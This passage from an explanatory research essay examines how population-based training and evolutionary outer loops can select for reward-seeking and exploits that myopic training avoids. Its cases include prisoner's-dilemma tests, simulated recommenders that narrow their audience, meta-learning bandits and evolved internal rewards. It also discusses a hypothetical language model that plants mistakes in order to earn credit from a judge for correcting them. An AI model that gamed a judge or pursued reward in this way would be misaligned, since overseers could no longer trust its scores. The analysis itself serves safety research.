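(At steps 1 and 3, a tie-break determines which agent is overwritten.) Defection spreads to one other agent while the reward from earlier cooperation lasts, then dies out.

Cooperation is harder to start. A lone agent that switches to cooperating among four defectors earns −1 at its first step, while the others earn −1/2. With T = 1, the outer loop overwrites it immediately. With T = 2, the agent's reward has reached 0 by the time the outer loop scores it, so the outer loop copies it instead. In the actual test, the agents started with random policies and random previous actions, so some were cooperating from the beginning even with T = 1.

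Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning as the control for the correlation. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. They again set the discount factor to 0 and used no outer loop, and the agent chose at random in 10% of steps. If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperating or defecting, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the agent would learn to defect. But when an agent mostly cooperates, cooperating earns about 0. Its first defection earns 1/2, which raises the estimate for defecting, but each repeated defection earns −1/2 and lowers it. The agent can then return to cooperating.

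In 3 of the 5 runs that Krueger and colleagues show first, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. In a set of 30 runs, 10 agents ended up mostly cooperating, with their estimates for cooperating and defecting both near −0.07. In the other 20, the estimates settled around −0.92 for cooperating and −0.45 for defecting. The failures persisted when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps, but they haven't been proved permanent.

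These failures occurred only when the researchers started the agent with "cooperate" as its previous action and gave it one invented memory in which defecting had earned −1/2. Without this setup, every agent learned to defect. Q-learning can therefore fail the test, but these results don't measure how often it would fail in ordinary use.

Neither cause is unique to populations, although PBT can combine them. The contrast with policy gradients also depends on the discount factor. With γ above 1/2, plain REINFORCE would also favour cooperation, because the net credit γ − 1/2 would be positive. The experiment supports the conclusion that an outer loop can reveal an incentive that designers rely on a myopic inner learner to hide, but not the broader claim that selection among agents finds more exploits.

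### Recommendations that reshape the audience

The news-site experiment used a larger learner, though the site and its readers were simulated. There were ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, the simulation drew a reader, with more loyal types more likely to appear. The recommender put one type of article at the top of the page, and the reader clicked on something according to their interests. Two things then changed:

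- The reader type's loyalty rose or fell in proportion to its interest in the top article.
- Its interest in that type of article rose slightly, at the expense of other interests.

The recommender was a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, trained by gradient descent to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 recommenders at a time, each with its own copy of the simulation, starting from the same readers. With PBT, the outer loop acted every 10 steps and selected for accuracy. It copied weights but didn't tune any settings. The researchers ran 20 trials with PBT and 20 without, using matching random seeds.

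PBT made the recommenders more accurate and sped up their training. The readers' interests and the mix of readers both changed faster under PBT, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, one type of reader usually made up nearly the whole audience.

Copying the weights of the more accurate recommenders was enough to produce these differences. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) likewise reports that populations can improve performance considerably without tuning any settings, because copying replaces unlucky agents with luckier ones. But PBT selects greedily, so the outer loop also has a limited horizon. A recommender that works to make its audience more predictable must benefit before the next round of copying, or a rival's weights may replace its own.

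More accurate recommenders could cause more drift because they are better at showing readers what they like. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders trained with and without PBT at equal accuracy. Those trained with PBT caused less drift when accuracy was below about 60%, and more when it was above that level. The researchers infer that a recommender has to be fairly good before it can act on the incentive.

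This evidence is weaker than the unit tests. A narrower audience is easier to predict, so accuracy and drift affect each other, and matching on accuracy doesn't fully separate the effect of PBT from the effect of being further along in the process. Readers in the simulation also drift whichever recommender they use, so the question is only how much drift PBT adds. The results held in other settings as long as the readers started out roughly evenly mixed and the audience changed faster than individual interests did. The network had enough weights to learn more than a simple habit, but the experiment measured clicks and drift, and doesn't show that a recommender represented or pursued its own accuracy.

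### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. It runs N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. Krueger and colleagues used a fixed rotation, in which learner i at step t is in copy

j = (i + t) mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. If N is larger than the interval, no learner returns to the same copy before the outer loop acts.

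With swapping, a learner that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma still gives up 1/2 in reward, but the learner swapped in next receives the resulting gain of 1. PBT ranks learners against each other, so cooperating hurts a learner's rank both by lowering its own reward and by raising a rival's. Swapping reduced cooperation and false predictions to nearly the level of plain learners. It also worked with the REINFORCE outer loop, and it kept every Q-learning agent from becoming mostly cooperative.

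In one exception, with 10 agents and an interval of 1, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time, possibly because copying soon fills a small population with near-identical agents. The next arrival is then likely to be a copy of the agent that just left, so a cooperator often benefits from the cooperation of the one before it. Biologists describe a similar effect in animals that help their relatives.

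In the news simulation, context swapping made no clear difference to the drift under PBT, and without PBT it mainly made learning harder. Swapping failed because the audiences diverged. Once one audience consists mostly of readers who like sport and another of readers who like politics, a recommender that has adapted to the first predicts badly in the second. The interval was not the cause, because there were 20 learners and the outer loop acted every 10 steps. Krueger and colleagues concluded that context swapping doesn't suit environments that diverge as these audiences did.

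The method also assumes that nothing a learner does in one copy affects the others. Designers can ensure this in a simulation, but a deployed system has only one set of real users, and they talk to each other.

### Myopic training of language models

Some safety proposals for language models depend on myopic training. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) combines short-sighted optimisation with approval that takes longer-term consequences into account. It aims to stop agents from learning multi-step plans that earn high reward in undesired ways, even when people can't recognise those plans. Krueger's results suggest that if a developer trained a population of these agents and kept copying whichever earned the most reward over whole tasks, the copying could favour the plans that the inner training was meant not to reinforce. The prisoner's dilemma results don't show how strong this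 effect would be in a language model.

*ai mistake seeding*, a speculative post on LessWrong, describes a hypothetical judge that rates a model's latest reply in a conversation and gives especially high marks for correcting an earlier mistake. A model could benefit from planting easy mistakes and fixing them later. Ordinary training wouldn't teach it to plant them, because the reply containing the mistake gets no credit for the later correction. But suppose developers train many models in stages, with each model continuing its own earlier conversations, and discard the worst models after each stage. A model that plants mistakes early could then outscore the others in later stages.

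The post extends the idea to a single model that writes the prompts for its own next round of training. Response habits compete inside the model, and a habit of making small mistakes and correcting them might spread as its mistakes fill up the prompts. This version seems less likely to work because all the habits face the same prompts, so a habit of correcting mistakes without making any would get the same score without the penalty for making them. Sharing prompts therefore acts like context swapping, in that part of the benefit of planting a mistake goes to other habits. With separate models and separate conversations, the model that planted the mistake gets the benefit, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The post presents this as a hypothesis and reports no experiments.

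It also dismisses evolutionary training of language models as too expensive for AI companies, but researchers have since tried a population-based version. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), an outer loop adjusts the settings of reinforcement learning while the models train. On Enigmata, a set of reasoning puzzles, the learning rate rose early and then fell, and the number of attempts at each task tended to increase later in training. The best model's lineage moved repeatedly between quite different combinations of settings.

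If the puzzles come from a fixed set, a model's answers can't make its later puzzles easier, so this incentive is absent. Researchers could introduce it by letting each model's earlier answers shape its later tasks. They could then train one group with copying and another without, keeping the inner training myopic and the reward the same in both, and count how often the models in each group give up marks now to get easier tasks later.

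## How an outer loop can build an inner learner that pursues reward

Each agent in Krueger's prisoner's dilemma was a single number, so it couldn't detect its reward, let alone pursue it. But if the rewarded action changes between episodes, training can favour a larger network that works out, as it runs, which action is currently rewarded. Researchers call this meta-learning, in which an outer loop shapes a system that itself learns in an inner loop. The result may be an agent that keeps adapting its behaviour to pursue reward, even after its weights have stopped changing.

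### A bandit whose arms swap

One of Turner's critics illustrated this with a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. At first, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. REINFORCE trains a simple network that takes no input and outputs a choice of lever, and the network learns to pull left every time. Training then stops, and someone swaps the rewards. The network keeps pulling left and gets no reward. Even if training resumes, the network rarely tries the right lever, so it unlearns its habit as slowly as it would learn a rare exploit.

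Suppose REINFORCE instead trains a recurrent network, which carries some of its internal activity from one step to the next. The network also receives its past rewards as input, and the arms swap from time to time during training. After training, the weights are frozen. When the arms next swap, the network pulls the old arm a few times, gets nothing, and switches to the other one. Because its weights are fixed, this learning takes place entirely in its activity.

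The number of failures it should tolerate depends on the game. Suppose the good arm pays 80% of the time and the bad arm 20%, with a 1% chance that they swap after each pull. After a long run of payouts on the left, the odds that left is still the good arm are about 74 to 1. A failure is four times as likely on the bad arm, so each one divides the odds by four. Allowing for the chance of another swap, the odds fall to about 16 to 1 after one failure, 3.8 to 1 after two in a row, and 0.94 to 1 after three. An ideal gambler would change arms after the third. A recurrent network with enough capacity and training should learn to do much the same, because no other way of playing earns more.

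REINFORCE has no model of the bandit and doesn't plan, but it can still produce a network that adapts as if it had a model. Evolution is therefore not the only method that can produce an agent that follows reward in this way. Turner's argument covers REINFORCE, so limiting the argument to model-free policy gradients doesn't rule out this route.

### When learning from reward pays

A simpler bandit shows when training favours an inner learner. Each episode lasts T pulls, and one arm pays 1 every time while the other pays nothing. The good arm stays the same throughout an episode, and it is the left arm in a fraction m of episodes. An agent that always pulls left earns mT on average. A learner that tries left first, and moves to the right if it gets nothing, loses only one pull in the episodes where right is good. Its advantage over the fixed agent is

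(1 − m)(T − 1)

If left is good in 90% of episodes and each episode lasts 100 pulls, the fixed agent earns 90 and the learner earns 99.9. The advantage disappears if the good arm never changes (m = 1), or if the episode ends before the agent can use what it has learned (T = 1). Learning may also reduce reward by k per episode, through things such as mistakes while exploring or a penalty for extra computation. Training then favours the learner only if (1 − m)(T − 1) is greater than k.

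The learner must also observe its reward, or a reliable sign of it, such as a light that comes on when the machine pays. And it needs memory, because a network that responds only to its current input can't use a payout from three pulls ago. Recurrent activity is one form of memory. The critic speculated that a large network without recurrent activity might use its own weights instead, if training continued through enough swaps. It could settle at a point where a few ordinary updates would flip its choice.

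A language model's memory includes the text it has already read and written. A coding model that runs tests and reads the results could therefore meet all the conditions. The solution that passes differs from task to task, the test results are a good indicator of reward, and they stay in the model's context while it makes its next attempt.

The choice of outer loop can matter when learning requires a sacrifice. Suppose one arm always pays 0.6, while the other pays either 1 or 0 on every pull of an episode, with equal chance. Trying the uncertain arm costs 0.1 on average at the first pull. Half the time it then gains 0.4 on every remaining pull, so over the whole episode the experiment is worth

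0.2(T − 1) − 0.1

This is positive for any episode of two or more pulls. A myopic policy gradient credits the first pull only with its immediate loss of 0.1, so it discourages experimenting. A genetic algorithm that scores whole episodes favours experimenting, as does a policy gradient that credits actions with later rewards. Adding whole-agent selection to myopic training could therefore produce an agent that seeks reward, whereas myopic training alone would produce one that only reacts to it.

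### Pursuing reward or applying a rule

The critic described the recurrent network as equivalent to a Bayesian model of its environment, and said the network maximises reward. But in the same comment, the critic gave a way to play that needs much less computation: add up the recent rewards, repeat the last choice if the total is high enough, and otherwise switch. This rule uses reward without predicting it or comparing plans. It isn't a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger's sense, because it doesn't search for anything.

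The bandit's payouts don't show whether a network predicts reward or applies the adding-up rule. They also can't show whether it prefers reward to the task, because getting payouts is the whole task. Researchers could learn more by changing the game after freezing the weights. Suppose a light sometimes came on before a swap during training. A network that predicts reward can change arms as soon as the light comes on, while one that applies the adding-up rule has to fail a few times first. In the critic's comparison, a person who hears that the cheese has moved goes straight to its new location, whereas a mouse may need several trips to the old one.

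During training, the network's reward input matched the payouts that the outer loop scored. Researchers could also separate the two by giving the network an input of 1 whenever it pulls the arm that pays nothing. If it settles on that arm, it is following the input rather than the payouts.

A simple rule can produce reward-seeking. Suppose the trash robot receives a signal at every button press and tends to repeat whatever it did just before the signal. If it knocks the button by accident, it may keep pressing the button, and if someone replaces the button with a lever, one accidental knock may be enough to make it start pressing the lever. The robot needs no model of levers or of its own training, so the lever test can detect an inner learner but can't show how sophisticated that learner is.

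### Changing the network and the learning rule

Ordinary training can only use the parts that a network's design provides. The simple bandit network had no memory and no reward input, so no setting of its weights could have made it a learner. Architecture search can add a recurrent connection or an input for the last reward, and it will tend to keep these parts if they raise the trained network's score. In the bandit with T pulls, they can raise the score by up to (1 − m)(T − 1). If the same action always gives the reward, they add nothing, and a search that penalises size will tend to remove them.

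Architecture search affects whether an inner reward-pursuer is possible, but removing the reward input may not prevent one. A robot with a camera can see a person press the reward button, and that sight may be as good a guide to reward as a direct signal.

An outer loop can also evolve the rule that turns experience into weight changes. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026), language models wrote new learning rules as code by rewriting one part of an existing rule or combining two rules. Each rule trained agents from scratch on five control tasks, with five runs per task, and its fitness depended on the best performance its agents reached. A new rule that was at least as fit as the population average replaced one of the weakest members. The search ran for ten generations, each taking about 30 hours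 on four processors.

The two best rules relied on planning. One learns a model of how the environment behaves, uses it to make short plans, and trains the agent's network to imitate them. The other simulates short futures with such a model and uses them to adjust the agent. After further tuning, both did better than PPO at driving an underpowered car up a hill and at making a simulated swimmer move forward. On a simulated two-legged walker, SAC, an established method, scored nearly three times as high as the better of the two.

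These results don't show that evolution tends to produce planning. Sygkounas and colleagues barred the search from using several standard techniques for estimating future reward, which left fewer alternatives. They also describe the rules as new combinations of existing mechanisms. The first rule plans during training, but the agent it produces is an ordinary network with two hidden layers and no memory. With its weights frozen, that agent couldn't adapt to a swap in the bandit. This search kept the network's architecture fixed, but a search that could also redesign it might produce an agent that does the planning itself.

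### Internal rewards that differ from the outer score

The second of these rules also trains agents toward controllability, roughly how much their actions affect what happens next. The outer score doesn't include controllability, so selection favoured a learning rule with an additional aim. Researchers have deliberately evolved or searched for internal rewards since the early 1990s, and the results show that selection can produce an agent that learns from reward without pursuing what the outer loop scores.

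Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. They placed simulated creatures in a world of plants, predators, trees and walls. Each creature inherited an action network, which chose its moves, and an evaluation network, which rated how good its current situation was. The action network's weights changed during the creature's life, while the evaluation network's weights stayed fixed from birth. If a move led to a situation with a higher evaluation, the creature became more likely to repeat it. Evolution could therefore shape both what a creature did at birth and what it would later learn to pursue. Populations that combined learning and evolution survived to the end of the simulation more often than those with only one.

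The original work reported few of its settings and no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials of each kind of population, stopping each trial after at most 2,000 steps. They also tried replacing the networks with short lists of soft if-then rules. The average number of steps before a population died out was:

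| Available to the population | Neural networks | Rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Neither (fixed random weights) | 905 | not tested |

Combining evolution with learning again did best for both designs. Evolution alone did worse than fixed random networks, perhaps because it had only 2,000 steps to work. Switching from networks to rule lists helped more than adding evolution to networks that could already learn, which shows how much a search over designs can contribute.

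Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, looked for the internal reward that would earn a learner the most fitness. Their agent lived for 75,000 steps in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and the corners differed from life to life. It gained 1 unit of fitness for each step on which it wasn't hungry. Water brought no fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 internal rewards, each giving values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and let an agent learn from each by Q-learning. The best was:

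| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

While the agent is hungry, which is most of the time, this reward penalises thirst by 0.04. Every internal reward that beat the best reward based on fitness alone also penalised thirst. But if a reward made relieving thirst too attractive, the agent drank so much that it ate too little.

The bottom row is stranger because it gives a higher reward for being thirsty. That hardly matters here because a fed agent has little control over when it gets thirsty again. If a thirsty agent could eat, the same reward would make it prefer to stay thirsty. The search selected reward values that worked in these grids, and they may not make sense elsewhere.

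In a second experiment, an agent got food by opening a closed box and eating on the next step. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best internal reward penalized a half-open box less than other hungry states, so agents learned to open boxes while they were still empty. This earned no fitness in the first half of their lives, but it meant they were ready to eat when food appeared.

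A learner with unlimited time wouldn't need this help, because it could discover that drinking and opening boxes lead to food. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a designer can sometimes get better results by giving a limited agent goals that differ from the designer's own. Because Singh's search was exhaustive, it shows which internal rewards selection would favour if they arose, but not whether evolution would find them.

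DeepMind evolved internal rewards on a larger scale with PBT. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag, in which two teams try to take each other's flag and carry it home. An agent makes thousands of moves in a game, and agents rewarded only for winning or losing learned nothing. The team therefore gave each agent internal rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Reinforcement learning trained the agent to collect these rewards, while PBT scored it by its estimated chance of winning. Weaker agents copied the network, settings and internal rewards of stronger ones, and each copied setting and reward had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%.

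These agents became better than strong human players on maps that neither had seen before. Agents trained on the game's standard points stopped improving before they reached that level. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evolved rewards, because the stronger agents also had a more elaborate memory. The outer loop was also limited, because the designers decided at the start which events were good or bad, and changes of 20% could alter the size of a reward but never its sign.

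The Capture the Flag agents also met the conditions for an inner learner. The map changed from game to game, the network had memory, and it received its previous internal reward as an input. PBT adjusted how often the slower part of the memory updated, though it couldn't add a memory or remove the reward input. If an inner algorithm formed and pursued this input, it would be pursuing points for flags and tags. It might chase one more tag when defending its flag would be more likely to win the game, and PBT would select against this only to the extent that it made the agent lose games.

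An agent of this kind is a reward-seeker with respect to its internal reward but a task-pursuer, in the broad sense, with respect to the outer score, because it aims at something that correlated with winning. Anyone who claims that an outer loop has produced a reward-seeker therefore has to specify which reward the agent seeks. To find out, researchers would have to make the internal reward and the outer score favour different actions.

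### How fixed behaviour replaces learning

In the simpler bandit, selection favours learning only while (1 − m)(T − 1) is greater than the fitness penalty k for learning. With 101 pulls per episode and a penalty of 1, the fixed agent beats the learner once left is the good arm in more than 99% of episodes. In an environment that stable, selection favours agents born with the right behaviour over agents that must learn it. This is part of the Baldwin effect, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who described in 1896 how learning can guide evolution.

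The other part comes earlier, when learning makes it easier for evolution to find the behaviour. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) reports that organisms that could learn evolved much faster than those that couldn't, even though offspring did not inherit what their parents had learned. The exploit described earlier needs three changes to a network and earns reward only when all three are present. Mutation alone very rarely produces them together, but if agents can learn missing changes during their lives, an agent born with two has only one left to learn. It starts using the exploit sooner and earns more reward than an agent born with fewer, so selection can accumulate the changes one at a time.

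The learner must be able to tell when it has found something useful. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that it needs an innate way to judge how its actions affect its fitness, and that this must evolve along with the behaviour it judges. Ackley and Littman's evaluation network plays this role. They let one successful population continue far beyond the original time limit. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe how, over more than 3 million steps, creatures first learned that plants were good and worth approaching, and selection gradually turned this into an inborn tendency.

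The long run also produced what Ackley and Littman called shielding, in which good inborn behaviour protects a bad learning system from selection. For example, creatures that run from predators from birth may rarely get close enough to learn anything about them. An evaluation network that wrongly treats predators as good would then do little harm, so selection would do little to remove it. If the inborn behaviour later failed, the creatures might learn to approach predators. An outer loop that scores only behaviour could likewise leave an agent with a harmful internal reward that it hasn't yet had a chance to act on.

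Because of the Baldwin effect, the reward-seeking agents that benefit first may not be the kind present at the end of training. If an exploit stays in the same place for long enough, inner learners may find it first and then be replaced by agents with an inborn habit of using it. Those agents won't follow the reward if it moves. This replacement happens only if learning puts agents at a disadvantage and mutation can produce the habit, so a population could also keep its learners indefinitely.

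### Lineages that adapt by mutation

Environments that keep changing don't always favour inner learners. Frans and Witkowski (2021), in *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective*, evolved simulated organisms that could not learn during their lives. In one experiment, each organism consisted of a point on a map and 16 numbers that determined how far away its offspring were likely to land. The map was worthless except for evenly spaced squares, whose values the researchers shuffled every ten generations. The population evolved to place its offspring either on the parent's own spot or 9 to 10 units away, the distance to the neighbouring squares. When the values never changed, the population evolved to produce as little variation as possible.

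The researchers also evolved networks to control a robot arm whose target moved every 50 generations. They then gave each population a new target and another 50 generations to adapt. On a scale where 0 is perfect, the population that had evolved with moving targets averaged −2.97, and one that had evolved with a fixed target averaged −5.20. A population starting from scratch averaged −9.98, though its best member did slightly better than the best member of either of the other two. When only the fittest organism survived each generation, the average was −34.59, because many of its offspring had harmful mutations. A lineage that adapts well needs time for its advantage to show, and it may die out before then if the offspring of the current fittest organism replace the rest of the population.

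In these experiments, adaptation happened only between generations. Each organism kept the same behaviour for life, so a population can follow a moving reward even though none of its members would detect the change. Whether selection favours this or an inner learner depends partly on how quickly the environment changes. Mutation and copying can keep up if the good arm of the bandit swaps every ten generations, but if it swaps several times within an episode, only an agent that learns while it runs can follow it.

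## How population size and evaluation noise limit what can be selected

A gain in average reward can affect training only if it shows up in agents' scores, which depend partly on luck. A robot may be given an unusually messy room, or a language model an unusually hard question. The size of the advantage needed to stand out from this noise depends on the number of episodes, the population size and how the method uses the scores.

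### Ranking two agents

Suppose one robot's true average score is 0.01 higher than another's, say because it uses an exploit that adds 1 to its score and is open in one episode in a hundred. Both robots' scores vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.5. If each robot runs n episodes, the difference between their measured averages has a standard deviation of about 0.5 × √(2/n), and the better robot comes out ahead with probability

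Φ(0.01 / (0.5 × √(2/n)))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a normally distributed number is less than x standard deviations above its mean.

After 100 episodes each, the probability of ranking the two robots correctly is 56%. After 5,000 it is 84%, and reaching 95% takes about 13,500. With this much noise, the PBT runs at DeepMind that scored members on their last ten episodes would rank the two robots correctly 52% of the time. The number of episodes needed is inversely proportional to the square of the advantage, so if the robots differed by 0.1 instead of 0.01, 50 episodes each would be enough for 84%.

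### How much of a winner's lead is real

Animal breeders have a similar problem, because a cow's milk yield reflects her feed and the weather as well as her genes. Their formula for the response to selection also works for agents:

R = i × V / S

R is the rise in the true average score after one round of selection. V is the variance of the agents' true averages, S is the standard deviation of their measured scores, and i depends on how strict the selection is (about 1.4 when only the top 20% reproduce). The selected agents' measured scores exceed the population's average by i × S, but on average only a fraction V/S² of that lead reflects higher true averages. Multiplying the lead by this fraction gives R = iV/S, assuming that scores are normally distributed and offspring are exact copies of their parents.

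If the agents' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the episode noise is 0.5 as before, the formula gives:

| Episodes per agent | Measured lead of the top 20% | True lead (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.222 | 0.0009 |
| 100 | 0.071 | 0.0027 |
| 5,000 | 0.017 | 0.0114 |
| Unlimited | 0.014 | 0.0140 |

An agent can reach the top by being good or by being lucky. The winners are usually luckier than average, so their measured scores overstate their true ones. When each agent is evaluated over 100 episodes, about 96% of the winners' lead is luck. Even if 100 agents were identical, the top scorer would measure about 0.125 above its true average.

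*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* compares populations of 8 and 16 on reasoning puzzles and reports best validation accuracies of 80.35% and 82.10%, respectively. Each figure is the highest single evaluation of any member, so the larger population had more chances to get a lucky score. If all the models were equally good, each was evaluated once, and the noise had a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of 16 would still beat the best of 8 by about a third of a point on average. The larger population also tried about 1.8 times as many combinations of settings, so some of the gain is probably real, but with only one run of each size, we can't tell how much.

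Testing the winners again, as Uber's team did before choosing an elite, reduces the problem. The algorithms in *Larger Offspring Populations Help the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm to Overcome the Noise* (2023) re-score the parent in every round, so one very lucky score can't protect it for long. But *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) finds that re-scoring made a simple algorithm with one parent and one child tolerate much less noise than it did without re-scoring. Requiring the child to win by a set margin worked better than re-scoring alone because it filtered out false progress. However, a margin also blocks real gains that are smaller than the margin, including small exploits.

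Even if more episodes made every score exact, differences in the robots' other skills could still hide the value of an exploit. Goldberg, Deb and Clark, in *Genetic Algorithms, Noise, and the Sizing of Populations*, call the variation that the rest of a solution adds when one part is being judged "collateral noise", and they derive how large a population must be for the good parts to stand out. Suppose the robots' skill at ordinary cleaning varies with a standard deviation of 0.1. Even with perfect measurement, a robot whose exploit is worth 0.01 would outrank a randomly chosen rival only 53% of the time. The genetic algorithms they study can recombine parts from different parents, but PBT and the mutation-only genetic algorithm copy each winner whole, so an exploit that first appears in a clumsy robot may be lost with it.

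### When luck decides which variant takes over

The earlier calculation, in which reward-seekers with a 1% advantage doubled relative to their rivals every 70 generations, assumed a population so large that luck averages out. In a small population, a variant with a real advantage can disappear by chance before it spreads. The Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out how likely a single new variant is to take over. For organisms that pass on one copy of each gene, as a copied network does, his formula is

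(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

where N is the population size and s is the variant's relative advantage in average number of offspring. A variant with no advantage takes over with probability 1/N, because every member has the same chance of becoming the ancestor of the whole population.

| Advantage (s) | N = 30 | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 2.5% | 0.3% | practically 0 |
| 0 | 3.3% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
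| 0.001 | 3.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 4.4% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 18% | 18% |

In a population of N = 30, a 1% advantage raises an agent's chance of taking over only from 3.3% to 4.4%, so luck mostly decides the outcome. At N = 10,000, the same advantage makes takeover about 200 times as likely as it would be without it. As a rule of thumb, selection has little influence on advantages or disadvantages much smaller than 1/N. If reward-seeking gave an agent a net disadvantage of 1%, a lone reward-seeker would still take over a population of 30 about one time in 40.

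The 1% variant takes over more often in larger populations because they produce more variants, even though each one is less likely to succeed (2.0% at N = 10,000, compared with 4.4% at N = 30 in the table). If each new agent has the same small chance of acquiring the exploit, exploiters take over 1.3 times as often as neutral variants at N = 30, and 198 times as often at N = 10,000.

In Kimura's model, reproduction is proportional to fitness, advantages are small and each generation entirely replaces the last. PBT instead ranks its members, overwrites only some of them in each round and trains all of them between rounds. Ranking makes the largest difference. With 100 episodes per score, the noise in each average has a standard deviation of 0.05, so an advantage of 0.01 is a fifth of that. If the members are otherwise equally good, this raises an exploiter's chance of ranking in the top fifth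 from 20% to 26% and lowers its chance of ranking in the bottom fifth from 20% to 15%. A score advantage of only 0.01 therefore gives the exploiter about 11% more copies than average.

A single exploiter in a large PBT population would then have about a one in three chance of taking over. The chance would be about one in nine with ten episodes per score, and 100% without noise. These figures leave out the gradient training between rounds, which can create new exploiters or undo the exploit. In the prisoner's dilemma tests, where gradient training worked against cooperation, cooperation appeared only in large enough populations.

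The effect of noise depends on how an algorithm chooses parents. In tournament selection, the best of a few randomly chosen agents becomes a parent. Miller and Goldberg, in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, modelled how larger tournaments make selection stronger. *Optimal resampling for the noisy OneMax problem* (2016) reports their result that noise doesn't change the strength of selection if agents instead reproduce in proportion to their measured scores. Lucky and unlucky scores cancel out in an agent's average number of copies, but they make the actual number more variable, which increases the role of chance. For agents that score about 1 with noise of 0.5, judged on a single episode, the 1% variant's chance of taking over a population of 10,000 falls from 2.0% to about 1.6%. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection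 noise in genetic algorithms*, review estimates of how much random change several selection schemes cause.

Large populations can compensate for noisy scores. *Runtime Analysis of the (μ+1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (2026) studies an older kind of evolution strategy, which keeps a population of parents instead of averaging. In its simulations, severe noise slowed small populations by several orders of magnitude but slowed large ones far less, and the best population size grew with the noise.

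In each of the two PBT runs that DeepMind traced, all the final agents descended from a single starting agent. This alone doesn't show that the ancestor was better than the rest, because repeated copying in a finite population eventually produces a common ancestor by chance, even if every agent is equally good.

### How closely ES follows the gradient

ES's estimate of the best direction can be very inaccurate, even though ES doesn't have to pick a winner. Near the current weights, a copy's reward depends mainly on u, the component of its random perturbation ε along the true gradient. If the scores are noiseless, standardising them to mean 0 and variance 1 turns each copy's score into roughly u. The ES step is then proportional to the average of u × ε over N copies.

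Along the gradient, this is the average of u², which is about 1. In each of the other directions, it is an average of N random products with mean 0 and variance 1, so its typical size is 1/√N. With d weights there are d − 1 such directions, and together they have a length of about √(d/N). The cosine of the angle between the step and the true gradient, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, is therefore about

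1 / √(1 + d/N) = √(N / (N + d))

For 30 copies of a model with 7 billion weights, the cosine is about 0.000065. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a distance: the model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful one.

In *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) measured the accuracy of ES gradient estimates on a problem where they could calculate the exact gradient. They trained a network with 3.27 million weights to recognise handwritten digits. With 10,000 copies per round, the ES estimate had a correlation of 3.9% with the exact gradient. The formula gives a best case of 5.5%. After 2,000 updates, the network classified 96.99% of the test digits correctly, compared with 98.69% for ordinary gradient descent.

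To find out how accurate the estimate would have to be, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the exact gradient until it was as inaccurate as the ES estimate. This produced almost the same learning curve as ES and ran much faster, so they could use it in place of ES. With a 20% correlation to the exact gradient, the noisy gradient reached 98.99% accuracy after 40,000 updates, compared with 99.11% for gradient descent. ES needed about 274,000 copies per round to reach that correlation. So ES with small perturbations approaches gradient descent as the population grows, but the last part of the improvement requires many more copies.

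### Why 30 copies can be enough

The length of the useful part of an ES step doesn't depend on the number of copies. A larger population only reduces the sideways movement, and sideways movement lowers reward only where the reward curves downward in those directions. In the model that Dailey and colleagues use, ignoring noise in the scores and some smaller terms, the expected gain from a step is

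α × |g| − α² × K / (2N)

where α is the step size, |g| is the steepness of the reward and K is the total downward curvature over all directions.

Suppose α and |g| are both 1, and 1,000 directions have a curvature of 0.01 each, so that K is 10. A population of 30 then loses only a sixth of the gain to sideways movement, even if the model has billions of other weights. If all 7 billion directions had this curvature, ES would need a population of more than 35 million to make any progress with steps of the same size. The population therefore has to be large compared with the total curvature, which doesn't depend on the number of weights alone.

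This makes small populations plausible if only a few directions matter for a task (the low-effective-dimension hypothesis). Earlier work on ordinary fine-tuning had suggested the same. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that for common pretrained models, adjusting a small number of combined directions could work as well as adjusting every weight.

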